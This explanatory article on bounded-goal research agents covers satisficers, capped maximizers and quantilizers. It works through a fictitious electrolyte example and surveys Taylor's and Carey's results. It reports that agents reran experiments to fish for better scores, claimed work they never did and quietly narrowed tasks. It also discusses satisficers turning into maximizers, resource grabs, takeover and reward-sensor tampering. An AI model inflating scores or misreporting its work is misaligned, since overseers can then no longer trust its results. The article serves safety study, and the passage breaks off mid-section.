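# Satisficing and quantilizing research agents, and whether they drift back toward maximizing

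## What is a bounded goal for an AI that does research?

A research agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out research steps on its own, such as picking hypotheses, running experiments, writing code and analysing the results. Its operators can give it an open-ended goal, such as "make as much progress as possible on batteries", or a bounded goal, which it can meet without pushing its results as high as they will go. "Find an electrolyte that survives 1,000 charging cycles" and "do the kind of thing a competent battery chemist would do" are both bounded goals. People are interested in bounded goals because they worry that an agent told to get as much as possible of something measurable could favour plans its operators would never accept. However, an agent with a bounded goal might still find reasons to maximize.

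### What research agents could do in autumn 2026

Much of the evidence on these agents comes from the companies that build them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post, says the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had still needed a person to step in at least once. A November update with the same title put agents' success on two-to-four-hour tasks at 46% in October, up from 23% in March, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks at 35%, up from 13%. The rate varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's Claude "led"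 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, where "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked without any human in the loop.

These are companies' measurements of themselves, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of its improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside test. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 with six days and $3,000 of model usage, and had the original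 papers' authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering, including debugging their rented hardware. Both of the agents' papers were clearly rejected, scoring 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. One agent had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on a method after five. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol went much the same way. Two papers is a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, but the faults they listed (hand-picked data, conclusions that did not follow) are hard to attribute to bias.

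Agents do best when someone else has already set the question. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from about 20% success on CORE-Bench in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. In this test, a model reruns the code and data behind a published paper. Larger experiments divide the work in the same way. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a preprint reporting that 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks. People chose the topics and budgets, and the agents did the coding, debugging and editing. The agents were better at checking results than at producing new ideas.

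The choice between whole lines of research, where a bounded goal would matter most, still belonged mainly to people. OpenAI said in September that people set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. But agents were beginning to contribute ideas. Pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September. Infobae reported that for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights.

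### What a proxy score leaves out

An agent that chooses between plans can rank them by a proxy score, the measurable quantity that its operators tell it to pursue. This score captures only part of what the operators want. For an agent researching battery electrolytes, the materials that carry ions between a battery's two electrodes, the score might be the number of charging cycles a test cell survives. The operators also want a material that does not catch fire, a laboratory in which nobody gets hurt, and an honest write-up, but the cycle count measures none of these. A plan's hidden harm is the harm that the proxy score leaves out. The operators and the agent may both know about this harm, but if it does not lower the score, it has no weight in the agent's choice.

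The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, gave two simple examples in *New paper*, its announcement of Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers. In one, an agent is tasked with making money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. In the other, an agent meant to cure cancer is scored on the cancer rate, which it lowers by giving people some other terminal illness.

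Operators should add penalties to the score for fires, crashes and deaths from other causes, which deals with the harms they have thought of. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that this cannot be enough for a very capable agent. The paper treats the score as a message from the designer to the agent and measures how many bits of information about the designer's real preferences the message contains. Under its assumptions, a score that stayed safe under full optimization would need an impractically large number of bits. The argument covers scores that a system learns from human judgements as well as scores that a programmer writes by hand.

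A bounded goal leaves the score as flawed as it was and limits how hard the agent pushes on it.

### Why "as much as possible" favours extreme plans

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking its intended target once someone optimizes it hard. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about British monetary policy in 1975. It applies to research agents in at least two ways.

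The simpler one is luck. Suppose a new training method does nothing, and its test result varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. If an agent runs it ten times and keeps the best result, that result will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that agents did this. The authors' organisation, Epoch AI, gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. The better of the two reached 15% of the human technique's gains after an adjustment for its slower training. Lacking real progress, both models repeated near-identical training runs and benefited from the variation. Transcripts show that both recognised this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely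 to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model during training).

The other way is more worrying because the high score can be real. Precautions take time and money. An agent that skips the fire test can screen more electrolytes in a week, and if the score leaves out fire safety, skipping the test raises the score with no penalty. Under an open-ended goal, such a gain is worth taking however high the score already is. The agent prefers a plan that scores 10 to one that scores 9.9, whatever else the plan does. A more capable agent searches more plans, so it finds more ways to raise its score by sacrificing things the score leaves out.

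Marklund and colleagues write $\hat r$ for the proxy reward and $r^*$ for what the designer really values. The agent picks the plan with the highest expected $\hat r$, but the designer gets the $r^*$ of the outcome. When the agent is weak, the gap between the two does little damage. In their example, a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software but acts at random would struggle even to get a change accepted, let alone bring down the grid. The danger grows as the agent becomes more competent, and Marklund and colleagues show that limiting its capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and yields something useful. Their argument assumes that pursuing an arbitrary goal with great skill turns out far worse than acting without any skill. Someone who thinks that most goals, pursued hard, would leave the world more or less intact has no reason to accept the conclusion.

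The evidence from current agents is mixed. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' logs and code and found no significant reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting its flaws. Their agents began with marketable claims and gave them up for duller negative results. Epoch's agents had a number to beat and these had an open question, but that difference may not fully explain the results. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write follow-up papers on 15 research directions proposed by scientists, in fields that included materials science and computational chemistry. About half of the directions had no single metric to optimize. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. None of the papers met the scientists' full list of conditions.

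Some of that may be incompetence, since the same agents also checked their own work leniently and shrank the task without saying so. The grader, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine models being graded, so its result as the most honest of them (it passed on 11 of 15 papers) is a little hard to trust. Still, a paper that looks finished is a proxy for finished research, and these agents were much better at producing papers that looked finished than at finishing the research.

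### Maximizers, satisficers and quantilizers

The rest of the discussion refers to three decision rules. Each uses an option's expected proxy score, which is the average of its possible scores weighted by their probabilities.

A maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected proxy score. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected proxy score reaches a "good enough" threshold. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of actions human researchers would plausibly take, ranked by proxy score.

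MIRI presents quantilizing as a formal version of satisficing, and both are meant to stop short of the best option. But they differ in what people must specify to set them up. A satisficer needs a number that counts as good enough, while a quantilizer needs an estimate of the base distribution, the probabilities with which a trusted source, here human researchers, would choose each option. Part of the appeal of a maximizer is that it needs neither.

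### Five plans for a better electrolyte

A small example lets us compare the rules. A research agent must find a better battery electrolyte and can choose one of five plans. The second column gives the share of human researchers who would choose each plan in the agent's position, the third gives the plan's proxy score, and the fourth gives its hidden harm.

| Plan | Share of human practice | Proxy score | Hidden harm |
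|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine replication of a known result | 0.50 | 3 | 0 |
| B: standard screening of candidate materials | 0.30 | 6 | 0 |
| C: careful new design | 0.15 | 8 | 0 |
| D: cutting corners on testing and safety | 0.049 | 9 | 10 |
| E: entering a forbidden line of inquiry | 0.001 | 10 | 1000 |

The numbers are fictitious. They describe no real laboratory, and the harm sits at the top of the score range by construction.

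Human practice has an average score of 0.50 × 3 + 0.30 × 6 + 0.15 × 8 + 0.049 × 9 + 0.001 × 10, or about 4.95. Its average harm is 0.049 × 10 + 0.001 × 1000 = 1.49. Two thirds of that harm comes from plan E, which one researcher in a thousand would choose. Human researchers in this example are therefore fairly safe but not harmless, and their average harm is low because so few of them would choose E.

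The maximizer picks E, which has a score of 10, about twice the human average, and a harm of 1000, about 670 times the human average. Neither the share column nor the harm column affects this choice. Because E scores two points more than C, the maximizer would still pick E if only one researcher in a billion would consider it, or if its harm were a million.

The table also illustrates Goodhart's law. If one unit of harm cancels one unit of score, the plans are worth 3, 6, 8, −1 and −990 to the operators. The proxy score ranks A, B and C correctly, and these make up 95% of human practice, so anyone who tested the score on ordinary research would conclude that it was a good measure. It fails only on D and E, the remaining 5%, and a maximizer chooses one of those two.

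The example makes the agent's choice easier than it would be in practice, since the agent knows every score exactly and has only five plans to compare. It also makes the highest-scoring plan the harmful one. In real research, some high-scoring plans harm nobody, and some low-scoring ones do a great deal of damage through carelessness. If the routine replication carried the harm of 1000 and the other four plans were harmless, half of all human researchers would choose the harmful plan, while the maximizer would be safe.

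## What does a satisficing research agent do?

A satisficing research agent looks for a plan that is good enough, takes it and stops looking. The idea comes from economics. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes how someone with limited knowledge and limited powers of calculation might choose. Economists had usually assumed that people know their options, work out what each would bring and pick the best. Simon saw no evidence that people do these calculations when a choice is at all complicated. In a paper the following year, he used the word "satisfice" for settling on an option that is good enough.

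### Search until something is good enough

In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. That price is the seller's aspiration level, the threshold between satisfactory and unsatisfactory offers. A rational seller would presumably still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon points out that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller can take the first satisfactory offer without knowing what later buyers would have paid.

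Satisficing also saves work. Simon tried it on two middle-game chess positions. Looking ahead sixteen moves, eight for each player, would normally mean considering about 10²⁴ legal sequences. By looking for a good move rather than the best one, he cut this to fewer than 100.

A research agent with plenty of computing power has less use for this saving. Its operators want it to stop early because the plans it would find by searching longer may be harmful. Suppose the agent in the electrolyte example has a threshold of 8 and considers the five plans in order of how common they are among human researchers. It rejects routine replication, which scores 3, and standard screening, which scores 6. It then accepts the careful new design, which scores 8 and has zero hidden harm, and never looks at plans D and E.

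That result depends on the order of the search. An agent that considered the plans in reverse order would take plan E, the forbidden line of inquiry, because E passes too. Simon noticed the same difficulty in chess. A player who finds one way to force checkmate rarely looks for another. When several exist, it is hard to predict which one the player will use unless we have a theory of the order in which players examine moves.

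An agent also needs some way to proceed when no plan passes. Simon says people can lower their aspiration level or widen the set of options they consider. Widening the search is riskier for a research agent, since the options it has not yet considered include those that human researchers rarely or never choose. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analysed a simple learning rule that widens the search in this way. Their agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown success rates. While every option falls short of the threshold, the agent tends to favour those it has tried least, and if the threshold is out of reach, it never settles on one. Letting the agent adjust the threshold to what it had observed reduced its losses. The options were simulated slot machines, where an odd choice loses only a little reward, but favouring the least-tried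 options could do more damage in a laboratory.

### Three rules that go by the same name

"Good enough" has a clear meaning when the agent knows exactly how each plan will turn out. But the results of research plans are uncertain, and in that case people use the phrase for at least three different rules. Here $U$ is a plan's proxy score, which the agent does not know in advance, and $E[U]$ is its expected value.

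- An expected-score satisficer accepts any plan with $E[U] \ge r$, where $r$ is the threshold.
- A probability satisficer accepts any plan that has at least a probability $p$ of reaching a target score $t$, so that $P(U \ge t) \ge p$.
- A capped maximizer takes the plan with the highest $E[\min(U, c)]$, where $c$ is a cap above which extra score counts for nothing.

An early draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953) listed both kinds of satisficer and a stricter rule that accepts a plan only if all of its possible outcomes are satisfactory. The published paper relies on the stricter rule. That rule suits chess, where a player can sometimes force a win, but it would rule out most research, because almost any experiment can fail. A learning algorithm called UCL is a modern counterpart of the probability satisficer. Shinriki and colleagues report that UCL can stop exploring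 once its chosen option meets the threshold with a high enough probability.

The three rules give different results for a gamble with a tiny chance of an enormous score. This example comes from a reader's comment on Stuart Armstrong's 2011 post on the LessWrong forum, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. An agent wants nine paperclips and can take a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ of them. The expected number is ten, so an agent that only checks whether the expected number reaches nine finds the gamble acceptable.

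In the electrolyte example, a sixth plan might have a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring ten billion and otherwise score 0. Its expected score is 10, so an expected-score satisficer with a threshold of 8 accepts it, although the plan will almost certainly score 0. A probability satisficer that requires a 95% chance of scoring at least 8 rejects it. A capped maximizer with a cap of 8 counts the ten billion as 8, which reduces the plan's expected score to eight billionths of a point. It therefore prefers the careful new design, which it values at 8.

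The expected-score satisficer and the capped maximizer are easy to confuse because both seem indifferent to scores above 8, but they apply that limit at different points. The satisficer averages the scores of all possible outcomes and then compares the average with 8, so one enormous score can make up for a billion failures. The capped maximizer reduces any score above 8 to 8 before averaging, so an enormous score can't make up for that many failures.

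An expected-score satisficer that accepts the gamble need not prefer it. Another reply in the discussion of Armstrong's post pointed out that such an agent would be indifferent between two plans that both meet its threshold, and would need some way to break the tie.

### Why a capped score still rewards doing more

The capped maximizer is still a maximizer, and it can nearly always raise its expected capped score by making success a little more certain. It looks like the safest of the three because it turns down long shots and gains nothing by scoring 10 instead of 8.

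The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's notes on the book, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it appears to have made them, it still gains more by checking the count than by doing nothing. Asking for an exact number or a range does not remove this incentive, because a sensible agent never puts the chance that it has miscounted at exactly zero.

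Suppose a research agent's score is capped at 8. The agent is 99% sure that its electrolyte reaches the cap, and it scores 0 if it is wrong, so its expected score is 7.92. Another round of tests and repairs might make it 99.9% sure and raise the expected score to 7.992, and one more round might raise it to 7.9992. Each gain is a tenth of the last but still positive, and the score does not fall when the agent uses more laboratory time, electricity or hardware. Bostrom calls the result infrastructure profusion, in which the agent turns large parts of the world within its reach into equipment for a goal that looked modest.

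An agent also maximizes if its utility is 1 when it reaches the threshold and 0 when it does not. Its expected utility is then the probability of reaching the threshold, so it tries to make success as certain as possible. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (Li, Wang and Zhou, 2025) formalises Simon's satisficing with utility functions close to this shape and links it to expected-utility maximization with machine-checked proofs. This may be a fair model of what a satisficing person wants, but it leaves out stopping once a result is good enough, which is what operators want from a research agent.

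One remedy is to penalize the agent for effort. If it loses 0.01 points for each round of tests, the agent in the example carries out one extra round, which gains 0.072, and skips the next, which would gain only 0.0072. The notes in *Superintelligence 12* make the related suggestion that an agent has less reason to invest in infrastructure if it has a short time horizon or a goal that takes few resources to meet. However, the penalty has to cover everything the operators care about. If it covers only the use of the agent's own laboratory's computers, the agent has a reason to use someone else's. The operators then have to list harms in advance, as they did with the proxy score.

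Whether the cap offers any protection depends on how capable the agent is. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argued that an agent with modest aims might not try to take over the world, because it would provoke opposition and could be defeated. This argument holds for the agent with a score of 7.92. If it gave up its electrolyte for a takeover with a 1% chance of success, its expected capped score would fall to at most 0.08. An uncapped maximizer would accept the same odds for a large enough prize. So a cap helps while drastic plans are risky. But Bostrom is concerned with an agent so capable that the drastic plan is also the reliable one, and a cap gives that agent no reason to hold back.

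Even ordinary uncertainty is enough to make a capped maximizer choose the forbidden inquiry (E) from the five plans. Suppose that each plan's result follows a bell curve around its listed score, with a standard deviation of one point. The careful new design (C) then has a 50% chance of scoring at least 8, cutting corners (D) has an 84% chance, and E has a 98% chance. With a cap of 8, their expected scores are about 7.60, 7.92 and 7.99. The agent gets no credit for a score above 8, but E's listed score is two points above the cap, so its result is the least likely to fall below 8.

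The probability satisficer does no better here if it requires a 95% chance of reaching 8, because only E passes. In this example, requiring reliability rules out every plan except the most harmful one, even though it sounds cautious. The expected-score satisficer would still accept C, but also D and E.

### What happens when several plans pass

Unlike the capped maximizer, a probability satisficer can stop once it has a plan with a 95% chance of success, because it has no reason to raise the chance to 96%. Bostrom objects that nothing guarantees the plan will be sensible. The first plan the agent thinks of might be to maximize the probability of success, with all the infrastructure that requires. The agent would adopt that plan because it meets the 95% threshold.

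In 2015 Armstrong argued that the main problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined. His earlier post had claimed that they have a reason to turn themselves into maximizers, but he now put less weight on that. He imagined an agent that needs an expected utility of only 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button, one minute from now, that makes a single paperclip. The agent could just wait and press the button. It could also rewrite itself as a maximizer of almost anything, or send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese, before pressing it. All of these options meet the threshold. A satisficer's instructions don't tell it to do the minimum required, although people imagine that it will, so anyone who wants that behaviour has to specify it.

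If effort does not lower an agent's score, the agent has no reason either to take a detour like the cream cheese or to avoid it. A person would not bother with it, because effort is unpleasant and they would gain nothing.

The five plans show how much the tie-breaking rule matters. If the scores are again certain and the threshold is 8, plans C, D and E all pass. The table compares four ways of choosing among them.

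| How the agent chooses among passing plans | Chance of C | Chance of D | Chance of E | Average score | Average hidden harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0 | 0 | 100% | 10 | 1000 |
| Equal chances | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 9 | about 337 |
| In proportion to human practice | 75% | 24.5% | 0.5% | about 8.26 | 7.45 |
| Lowest passing score | 100% | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

All four agents are satisficers with the same threshold, but their average harm ranges from 0 to 1000. A satisficer that picks the highest-scoring plan acts as a maximizer whenever any plan meets the threshold. One that gives every plan meeting the threshold an equal chance is as likely to pick a plan that one researcher in a thousand would choose as one that 150 in a thousand would choose.

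Taking the lowest passing score, which is close to what people mean by doing the minimum, gives the best result here only because harm happens to rise with score among the passing plans. If C and E swapped scores, E would have the lowest passing score, and this agent would choose it every time, with a harm of 1000. The agent that follows human proportions would still have an average harm of 7.45, because its choice among passing plans does not depend on their scores.

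Each passing plan's chance of being chosen is its share of human practice divided by the total share that passes, which is 0.15 + 0.049 + 0.001 = 0.2. Plan D then has a chance of 0.049 / 0.2 = 0.245 and plan E a chance of 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005. The average harm is 0.245 × 10 + 0.005 × 1000 = 7.45, five times the average of 1.49 for human practice as a whole.

This agent is also a quantilizer. Plans C, D and E are the top-scoring fifth of what human researchers would do, and a quantilizer with q = 0.2 draws from that fifth in the same proportions. A satisficer's operators set the threshold, which determines q as the share of human practice that reaches it, whereas a quantilizer's operators set q and the threshold follows. Raising a satisficer's threshold can greatly increase harm even when the change may seem small to the operators. If they raise it from 8 to 8.5, only D and E still pass, q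 falls from 0.2 to 0.05, and the average harm rises from 7.45 to 29.8.

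## What does quantilizing over human research practice guarantee?

In the paper on quantilizers that MIRI announced in 2015, Jessica Taylor proved that an agent drawing from the top fraction q of human practice does at most 1/q times as much harm, on average, as the humans do. The result holds even if neither the agent nor its operators know which plans are harmful. The satisficer that follows human proportions draws from the top fifth of human practice, so its limit is five times the average human harm, and it reaches that limit.

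### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer ranks the options by expected proxy score and works down from the top, adding up their shares of the base distribution until the total reaches q. It then draws one of these options at random, in proportion to their shares. Write $p(a)$ for the share of human researchers who would choose option $a$, $Q(a)$ for the chance that the quantilizer chooses it, and $M$ for the score at which the running total reaches q. Then

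$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} p(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ scores above } M \\ \text{the remaining probability} & \text{if } a \text{ scores exactly } M \\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ scores below } M \end{cases}$$

The middle line covers the case, which is common, where q falls partway through an option. At q = 0.1, plans E and D together have a share of 0.05, so the other 0.05 comes from plan C, which has a share of 0.15. The quantilizer therefore picks E 1% of the time, D 49% and C 50%. Several options can also tie at $M$. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, ranks tied options in an arbitrary order, while *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their shares. Both methods give the same guarantee.

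With q = 1, the agent imitates human researchers. As q approaches zero, it behaves more like a maximizer, but it still picks only plans that some human researcher would choose.

### Why average harm grows by at most a factor of 1/q

The proof first shows that no option becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so $Q(a) \le p(a)/q$. Options above $M$ get exactly $p(a)/q$, and options below $M$ get nothing. The option at $M$ gets the remaining probability. This is at most $p(a)/q$, because the base probabilities of this option and all those above it add up to at least $q$, so dividing each by $q$ gives a total of at least 1.

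Now let $h(a)$ be the hidden harm of option $a$, which can be any number from zero upwards. Multiplying both sides by $h(a)$ and adding up over all the options gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,h(a).$$

The left side is the quantilizer's average harm, and the sum on the right is human researchers' average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most 10 times as much harm on average as human researchers, and one with q = 0.01 does at most 100 times as much.

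The proof assumes nothing about $h$ except that it is never negative, so the harm could be a fire, a fabricated result or something nobody has thought of. The operators therefore don't have to list the harms in advance, but they need good reason to believe that human practice does little harm on average.

The five plans show what the bound amounts to at different values of q.

| q | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Chance of D | Chance of E | Average score | Average harm | Upper bound on harm |
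|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 4.95 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 60% | 30% | 9.8% | 0.2% | 6.90 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 8.51 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 10% | 9.10 | 109 | 149 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 10 | 1000 | 1490 |

At q = 0.5, the agent scores about 2 points more than human researchers and does twice as much harm as they do. At q = 0.1, it gains another 1.6 points and does ten times as much harm as human researchers, which is the most the bound allows. The harm reaches the bound because it all comes from plans D and E, which together make up the top 5% of human practice. Any quantilizer with q of at least 0.05 keeps all of both plans and divides their shares by q.

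Harm need not be concentrated in the highest-scoring plans. If harm were unrelated to score, a quantilizer would do the same average harm as human researchers at any q. If the only harmful plan were routine replication, which scores in the bottom half, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would do no harm. But skipping precautions often raises a research agent's score, so the actual harm is probably closer to the worst case than to either of these.

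The guarantee concerns averages. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 still enters the forbidden line of inquiry once in a hundred choices, compared with once in a thousand for human researchers. The guarantee also covers only a single choice, so an agent that makes many choices in a row needs a separate analysis.

### No other rule with this guarantee scores higher

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected score of any rule that offers the same protection. Any such rule has to pick each option with probability at most $p(a)/q$. If it picked an option more often than that, and that option were the only harmful one, the rule would do more than 1/q times the harm that humans do on average.

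At q = 0.1, the limits are 0.01 for E, 0.49 for D, 1.5 for C, 3 for B and 5 for A. A rule has to distribute a total probability of 1 without exceeding any of them. A quantilizer gets the highest average score possible within these limits by filling them from the top, giving E its full 0.01, D its full 0.49 and C the remaining 0.5. Any other distribution leaves some probability on a lower-scoring plan when a higher-scoring plan has room for it.

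An agent that followed a simpler rule and always chose plan C, the careful new design, would score 8 and do no harm, while the quantilizer with q = 0.1 scores 8.51 and does 14.9 in harm. But we can tell that C is the better choice only because we can see the harm column. Only 15% of human researchers would choose C, so the agent that always chooses it is 6.7 times as likely to do so. If C were the harmful plan, that agent would do 6.7 times the human average harm. A quantilizer with q = 0.15 has the same worst case and a higher score, 8.34.

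The same reasoning counts against a common way of combining imitation with maximizing, in which an agent maximizes a weighted sum of a plan's score and its resemblance to human behaviour. Suppose the agent adds to each plan's score a weight times the natural logarithm of the plan's human share. It always chooses C with a weight of 1, D with a weight of 0.5, and E with a weight of 0.1. Changing the weight makes the chosen plan more or less typical of humans, but the agent still puts all its probability on one plan. Carey points out that the problem is worse when plans vary continuously, as they would if an electrolyte could contain any concentration of salt. Each exact plan then has a human share of zero, and there is no limit to how badly an agent that settles on one of them might do.

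### What changes when plans can have hidden benefits

Plans can be better or worse than their proxy scores suggest, but the analysis so far has counted only unmeasured harms. Carey writes the true value of an option as $U(a) + I(a)$, where $U$ is the proxy score and $I$ is the unmeasured value, which can be positive or negative. The operators know only that the average of $I$ over human practice is at least $-k$. Carey then looks for the rule with the highest floor, which is the average true value that the rule is sure to reach whatever $I$ turns out to be. Which rule that is depends on the limits on $I$.

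| Unmeasured value of a plan | Rule with the highest floor |
|---|---|
| Has an upper limit, no lower limit | A quantilizer, with q possibly as high as 1 |
| Has a lower limit, no upper limit | Imitation or maximizing, whichever has the higher floor |
| Has no limit in either direction | Imitation |

If hidden benefits have an upper limit $c$, a quantilizer's floor is its average score minus $k/q$ and minus $c(1-q)/q$. In the electrolyte example, $k$ is 1.49. With no hidden benefits ($c = 0$), the floor at $q = 0.5$ is 6.90 − 2.98 = 3.92. Imitation has a floor of 4.95 − 1.49 = 3.46, so quantilizing gives the better guarantee.

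If a plan can be up to 1 point better than its score, the quantilizer's floor drops to 2.92, while imitation's stays at 3.46. Routine replication might have this hidden benefit. Half of human researchers choose it, so the benefit would add 0.5 to the human average. The other four plans could then contain an extra 0.5 of harm without lowering that average. The quantilizer never replicates anything, so it would lose the benefit and double the extra harm. On these numbers, if hidden benefits can exceed about 0.46 points, no value of q gives a better floor than plain imitation.

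Maximizing does well when losses have a known, modest limit. If no plan could be more than 5 points worse than its score, the maximizer would be sure of at least 10 − 5 = 5. Imitation would still be sure of 3.46, but the quantilizer with q = 0.5 would be sure of only 6.90 − 5 = 1.90, since a large enough benefit from replication could hide a loss of 5 in every plan it might pick. With a possible loss of 1000, the maximizer's floor would be −990, and imitation would be the better choice. Carey's proof shows that the floor of any rule is at most a weighted average of the floors for imitation and maximizing, so it can't be higher than the better of the two. The theorem itself claims that it can't be higher than either one, which doesn't follow.

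When hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, any departure from human practice can go arbitrarily wrong, and only exact imitation avoids this risk. Suppose that replication has a hidden benefit of 600, because it exposes false results that other laboratories rely on, and that standard screening has a hidden harm of 1000. Leaving aside D and E, the human average is 0.50 × 600 − 0.30 × 1000 = 0, so human practice looks harmless. The quantilizer with q = 0.5 never replicates and screens 60% of the time, so its average unmeasured value is −600. Multiplying the hidden benefit and harm by a thousand would leave the human average at zero but lower the quantilizer's to −600,000.

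### Which of these cases research falls under

Open-ended research looks most like the case without limits. In 1928 Alexander Fleming was studying staphylococcus bacteria when he noticed that a mould had killed some of them. No score for progress on staphylococci would have included the value of penicillin. The harm research can do also has no obvious limit.

MIRI acknowledges the difficulty: Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

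The 1/q bound still holds if the operators count harms separately from benefits. In the last example, screening gives human practice an average harm of 300, and the quantilizer's average harm is 600, exactly twice as much. The operators' mistake was to look at the net effect of human practice, which was zero. Most people who think science has done more good than harm are also judging benefits minus harms. To use Taylor's bound, operators need an estimate of the harms alone. Those could be much larger than the net effect, and a quantilizer might multiply them while losing the benefits that used to offset them.

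How likely this is depends on which plans have the unmeasured benefits. If the benefits are spread evenly over high-scoring and low-scoring plans, a quantilizer's plans will have as much of them, on average, as human researchers' plans do. But they may be more common among the plans it drops. Replications and undirected exploration, for example, may score badly on a measure of progress and still be valuable to other researchers.

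The assumption of an upper limit is easier to accept for narrow work. An agent that tests a fixed list of salts for cycle life is unlikely to produce a large benefit that the test doesn't measure, though it could still cause unmeasured harm, such as a fire. Much of what agents do in 2026 is closer to this, because people still choose most of the research questions. Even here there is reason for caution, because a hidden benefit of half a point was enough in the example to make imitation the safer choice. Taylor also proposed "targeted-impact" quantilization, which requires the agent to have a low impact only within a domain that the operators specify. This might bring more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional rise in cost, but the operators would have to know which domain to specify.

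### Early tests on games and simulated robots

Carey tested quantilizers on three control tasks, changing the reward in each so that the agent saw only a proxy for the true one.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far to the right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
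| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot | 3,835 | Forward lean at the ankle | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Score in the game | Score, with a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to copy those. The imitator learned from all the demonstrations. The maximizers were reinforcement learning agents, trained by trial and error to maximize the proxy reward directly.

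In all three tasks, the maximizer got a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers beat it on true reward. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat the imitator, but those with larger q were hardly better than the imitator. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong, since imitation was one of the baselines and quantilizers clearly beat it only in Hopper.

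The results don't follow the theory closely either. Video Pinball is the only task in which the unmeasured value has an upper limit, because the penalty can only lower the true reward. Quantilizing should therefore have done best there, but it did best in Hopper, where it had no guarantee.

The amount of data may be part of the explanation. The theory assumes that the agent can draw from the base distribution, but Carey's quantilizers had only a sample of human behaviour and learned to imitate the best part of it imperfectly. The top 1% of demonstrations is about 38 runs for Hopper and about four games for pinball. A network that learns from four games may play worse than one that learns from 380, even if the four games are better.

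Hopper also had a helpful proxy. Among the human players, leaning forward was correlated with better performance, so ranking runs by lean picked out ones that were better than average. The maximizer fell over when it optimized the same measure. A quantilizer needs this pattern, in which the score is informative within the range of human behaviour and misleading outside it.

### Choosing at random when some rewards are false

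*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a different failure, in which the reward an agent sees is correct in most situations and false in a few. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The paper first shows that no agent can deal with this problem in general, because if any reward might be false in any way, even the best agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst agent.

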